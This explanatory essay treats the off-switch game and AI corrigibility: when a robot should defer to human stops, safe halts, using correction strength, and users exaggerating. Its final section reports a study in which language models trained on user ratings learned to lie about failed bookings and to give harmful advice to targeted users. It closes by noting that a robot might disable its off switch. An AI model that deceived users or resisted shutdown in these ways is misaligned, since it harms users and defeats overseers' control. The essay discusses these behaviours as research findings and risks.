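Suppose the robot thinks that U is equally likely to be 4 or −2. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the robot waits, a rational person will allow the action when U is 4 and switch the robot off when it is −2, so waiting is worth 2. In general,

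incentive to wait = average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that letting a rational person decide whether to switch a robot off never lowers the expected value of the outcome for that person, and raises it whenever the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad for them. Even a robot that is almost sure its action is good therefore has no reason to disable its off switch.

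This changes if the person makes mistakes. If they are noisily rational with a beta of 1, waiting is worth 1.84 in the example. With a beta of 0.1 it is worth 0.75, so the robot would do better by acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean m and variance v, they show that

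incentive to wait = v × average slope − |m| × P(person overrules the robot)

The robot has more reason to wait when it is unsure of U and the person's chance of giving permission rises quickly as U rises. It has less reason to wait when it expects the person to go against its best guess at random.

### What a stop reveals

A robot stopped by a rational person can infer that U is negative, but not how negative. If its belief before the stop was a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 5, its new estimate is about −4, with a standard deviation of about 3. The size of that estimate comes from the robot's earlier belief, not from how the person pressed the button. The force of the press could indicate how negative U is, if the robot could interpret it.

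The robot doesn't need to know how strongly the person disapproves in order to stop. Being off is worth 0, which is better than either −1 or −10. The strength of the disapproval becomes useful later, when the robot has to weigh the same behaviour against a benefit.

### The case for obeying every stop

Obeying a noisily rational person's mistakes also does little harm, because such people mostly err when little is at stake. With a beta of 1, they wrongly stop an action worth 1 about 27% of the time, and one worth 5 about 0.7% of the time. Multiplying each chance by the action's worth gives an average loss of 0.27 for the first action and 0.03 for the second. The average loss never exceeds 0.28, whatever the action is worth. A robot that obeyed only forceful stops would avoid some of this loss, but it would also teach people that they have to use force to stop it.

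*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's weights from their orders and does what is best under those weights. The inferring robot does better if the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is right. In simulations, though, it could do worse than the obedient robot when its model lacked features the person cared about. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

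The robot could also obey its first ten orders and test, for each one, whether any weights it can represent would make that order the best choice. If it often finds none, it is probably missing a feature, so it goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

Designers can also build in obedience without relying on the robot's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes reward functions that guarantee deference to a stop. *The Oversight Game* (2025) calls this approach "lexicographic", meaning that some goals take absolute priority over others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends putting shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning. Under either approach, a poor estimate of how strongly someone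 disapproves can't prevent a stop.

### Accidents and dangerous halts

People also touch robots by accident. *Hey, robot! An investigation of getting robot's attention through touch* (Lehmann, Rojik and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of a humanoid robot moving through a crowd, in which the unintended contacts included impacts and pushes. The limit of 0.28 doesn't apply to these, because a bump is equally likely whether or not the robot is doing something valuable. If one action in ten gets a bump and each action is worth 5, obeying the bumps loses 0.5 per action on average.

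Most of that loss disappears if the robot can resume. A robot that pauses for five seconds after each of 30 bumps an hour loses about 4% of its time. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends pairing every means of interruption with a safe way to resume if the interruption was unwarranted. Learning from the bumps could do more lasting harm, since each one would change the robot's weights for later tasks. The system in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* detects a contact before classifying it, so a robot built this way could pause on detection and wait for the classification before changing its weights.

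A stronger objection is that halting can be dangerous. A robot arm that goes limp when someone hits the button will drop the coffee, and a car that stops dead in a fast lane may cause a crash. Engineers deal with this by specifying in advance what "stop" means for each machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), an international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop to override all other functions without creating additional hazards. The stop may reverse the machine's motion as well as halt it. The person pressing the button shouldn't have to consider the consequences, so the designer must. The European Union's machinery rules similarly require that loads can't fall when the operator stops the machine. They don't require an emergency stop on machines where it would not lessen the risk.

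None of this requires estimating how strongly the person disapproves. The system should halt in the same safe way whether they tap the button or slap it.

A safe halt is harder to define for software agents. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", although the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed this and the Act's other obligations for such systems. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on which part of it was stopped and what was preserved at each step. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done elsewhere, such as sending a payment. The Singapore document therefore asks for ways to reverse an agent's actions as well as halt them. It also recommends matching the intervention to the severity of the problem, from slowing the agent down to terminating it. That is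 reasonable when operators measure the severity themselves, but riskier if the agent infers it from someone's tone, because a polite objection to a severe problem would only slow the agent down.

### When the person lacks information

A person may also stop something useful, or allow something harmful, because the system knows things they don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system they have, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

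| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person has version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Person has version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, a rational person with version 1 will refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, and a person with version 2 will agree, so the average result is 1. If the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, the average is 1.75. Acting without permission can therefore be better for the person even though they make no mistakes.

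But if the assistant tells the person which code it has, they can choose correctly every time, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues proved that a system that can share everything it has observed can always leave the decision to a rational person. They also found that limited communication can make the best policy defer less often, so letting a system give a brief warning won't always make it defer more.

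### Using strength in a later plan

Suppose someone stopped a robot from carrying a mug over their desk. From past objections, the robot estimates that the harm to the person is either 1 or 10, with equal chance. The next day it has a plan that would benefit them by 3 but includes the same behaviour. The expected harm is 5.5, more than the benefit, so the robot should avoid the plan.

Now suppose the robot also noticed that the correction was soft. People correct softly in 80% of cases where the cost is 1 and in 20% of cases where it is 10, so there is an 80% chance that the cost is 1. The expected cost falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, so going ahead gains 0.2 on average but has a 20% chance of losing 7.

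If the robot asks first, it can go ahead when the cost is 1, gaining 2, and drop the plan when the cost is 10. After a soft correction, asking first is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, minus the cost of asking.

| What the robot knows | Expected cost | Value of going ahead | Value of asking, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person objected | 5.5 | −2.5 | 1.0 |
| The person objected softly | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
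| The person objected forcefully | 8.2 | −5.2 | 0.4 |

After a soft correction, asking is the best choice as long as the penalty for asking is less than 1.4. Going ahead without asking is fragile because it has a positive expected value only if soft corrections are more than 78% reliable. At 75%, the expected penalty is 3.25, and going ahead loses 0.25 on average. Nobody has measured the reliability of real corrections precisely enough to distinguish 75% from 80%.

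Knowing the strength of an objection is most useful here for deciding when to ask. If the penalty for asking is below 0.4, the robot should ask after every objection, and knowing the strength adds nothing. If the penalty is 1, a robot that ignores strength gains nothing by asking, while one that asks only after soft corrections gains 0.6 each time it asks, an average of 0.3 per objection. If the robot can't ask, knowing the strength adds only 0.1 per objection.

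The scale of the estimates also matters. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot using the best-fitting weights takes the same actions even if it assumes the wrong beta, because the error multiplies all its weights by the same number. That result doesn't apply here, because the robot knows the gain of 3 from another source. Doubling the estimated costs would raise 2.8 to 5.6, which exceeds the gain and reverses the decision.

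### Questions that people ignore

The off-switch game assumes that waiting carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues note that its main results depend on this, but every question takes up someone's time. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, works out when a question is worth asking, using a warehouse robot that wants to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way. The grasp would be worth −840 on average to the supervisor, compared with 430 on a sound shelf, and asking carries a penalty of 100.

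The supervisor can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. To them the grasp looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so they would say yes if the robot asked. Because the robot can predict this, it grasps without asking, and the shelf collapses.

If the robot and the supervisor both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the question serves as a warning and the supervisor stops the grasp. The robot is unsure about the supervisor's priorities and assigns a 50% probability to the supervisor minding this much. Asking then avoids an expected loss of 0.5 × 840 = 420, well above the loss of 100 from asking. In Tong's model, the robot should ask whenever the probability that the supervisor would mind this much is above 100/840, or about 12%.

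This argument is theoretical, but it suggests how to word a question. "May I carry the mug over your desk?" invites a quick yes, so the robot could instead ask, "You stopped me doing this yesterday. Was it a serious problem?" so that the person knows why it is asking.

### Exaggeration

If forceful objections change a system more, people may start to exaggerate. A person has little reason to exaggerate when the robot pursues only that person's reward. In the desk example, someone who pretends that a cost of 1 is 10 misses out on a plan worth 2 to them. The temptation arises when several people share a system.

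Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, analyse systems that average people's reports. They look for equilibria, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own report. If everybody wants a different result, all but at most one person makes the most extreme report possible in equilibrium. Suppose two people can each request a height for the mug between 0 and 60 centimetres, and the robot uses the average. The first wants 35 and the second wants 45. Honest requests would give 40. In equilibrium, the first asks for 10 and the second asks for 60, so the mug travels at 35.

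Using the median removes this incentive. If three people want 35, 45 and 50, the robot uses 45, and the person who wants 50 gains nothing by asking for 60. But the median ignores how much each person minds, which is the information a graded refusal was supposed to add.

People can exaggerate even when a system records only choices. A learner that uses the noisily rational model takes more consistent choices as a sign of a stronger preference. Under that model, someone who prefers a low path by 1 picks it 73% of the time. If they pick it 99% of the time instead, the learner infers a difference of 4.6. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one person misreporting in this way can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. It also proves that any method that makes honesty everyone's best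 strategy can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total reward for k people. The paper's compromise is a method that estimates each person's weights separately, takes medians, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Under some further assumptions, this leaves people only a small incentive to misreport. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) likewise limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, without eliminating the gain.

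These proofs are about people who calculate their best strategy, but there is some evidence that real people adapt too. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online experiment in which participants' behavior depended on what they had read about how a recommendation algorithm worked and on whether they expected personal recommendations. In a survey, people described both helping such algorithms and hiding information from them. Neither part of the study involved robots or showed that people exaggerate their disapproval. Exaggeration may be less common with pushes than with messages, because pushing harder takes more effort than typing in capital letters.

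### Quiet and weak users

A learner that relies on force may also give too little weight to corrections from people who can't push hard or prefer not to. This claim rests on reasoning and has not been tested directly. Suppose someone with weak arms always corrects softly. Their soft correction gives no information about the cost, so the robot's estimate should stay at 5.5 in the desk example. A robot that applies the 80% figure anyway will estimate 2.8 and go ahead, expecting to gain 0.2 but actually losing 2.5 on average.

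Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would withhold the switch from a toddler because the toddler's reasoning is limited, and they say this reason clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. A robot that reads weak pushes as weak objections makes the mistake of discounting a person's objection because of a physical limitation.

Comparing people with their own baseline helps, but a new user doesn't have one yet. Until the robot has established a baseline, it could let a forceful correction raise its estimate of disapproval without letting a soft one lower it. In the desk example, this rule loses an average of 0.1 per objection with typical users but saves the weaker person 2.5 per objection. It would also make exaggeration more rewarding. Asking is better when it isn't too burdensome, because a spoken answer doesn't depend on arm strength, although some people will still play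 down their objections.

### Making it harder to object

A system that earns more reward when corrections are mild can improve its score by behaving better or by making objections less likely. A robot arm that measured corrections by displacement could improve its score by becoming stiffer, because the same push would then move it less.

No study has shown a robot learning to do this, but there is evidence of something similar in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of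 the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

In a separate test with simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users and give them harmful advice while advising the others appropriately, so an average complaint rate would have hidden the problem. Adding safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Filtering the training conversations with another language model worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated and their ratings weren't graded by strength, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen with real people or with graded complaints.

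The robot in the off-switch game has less reason to suppress objections because it treats a press of the switch as evidence about U, and its reward is U whether or not anybody complains. It would gain nothing by hiding a failed booking, because the person would be just as badly off. But this protection depends on the press being the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other ways to learn about U may have an incentive to disable the switch, find out what it can, and then decide for itself.
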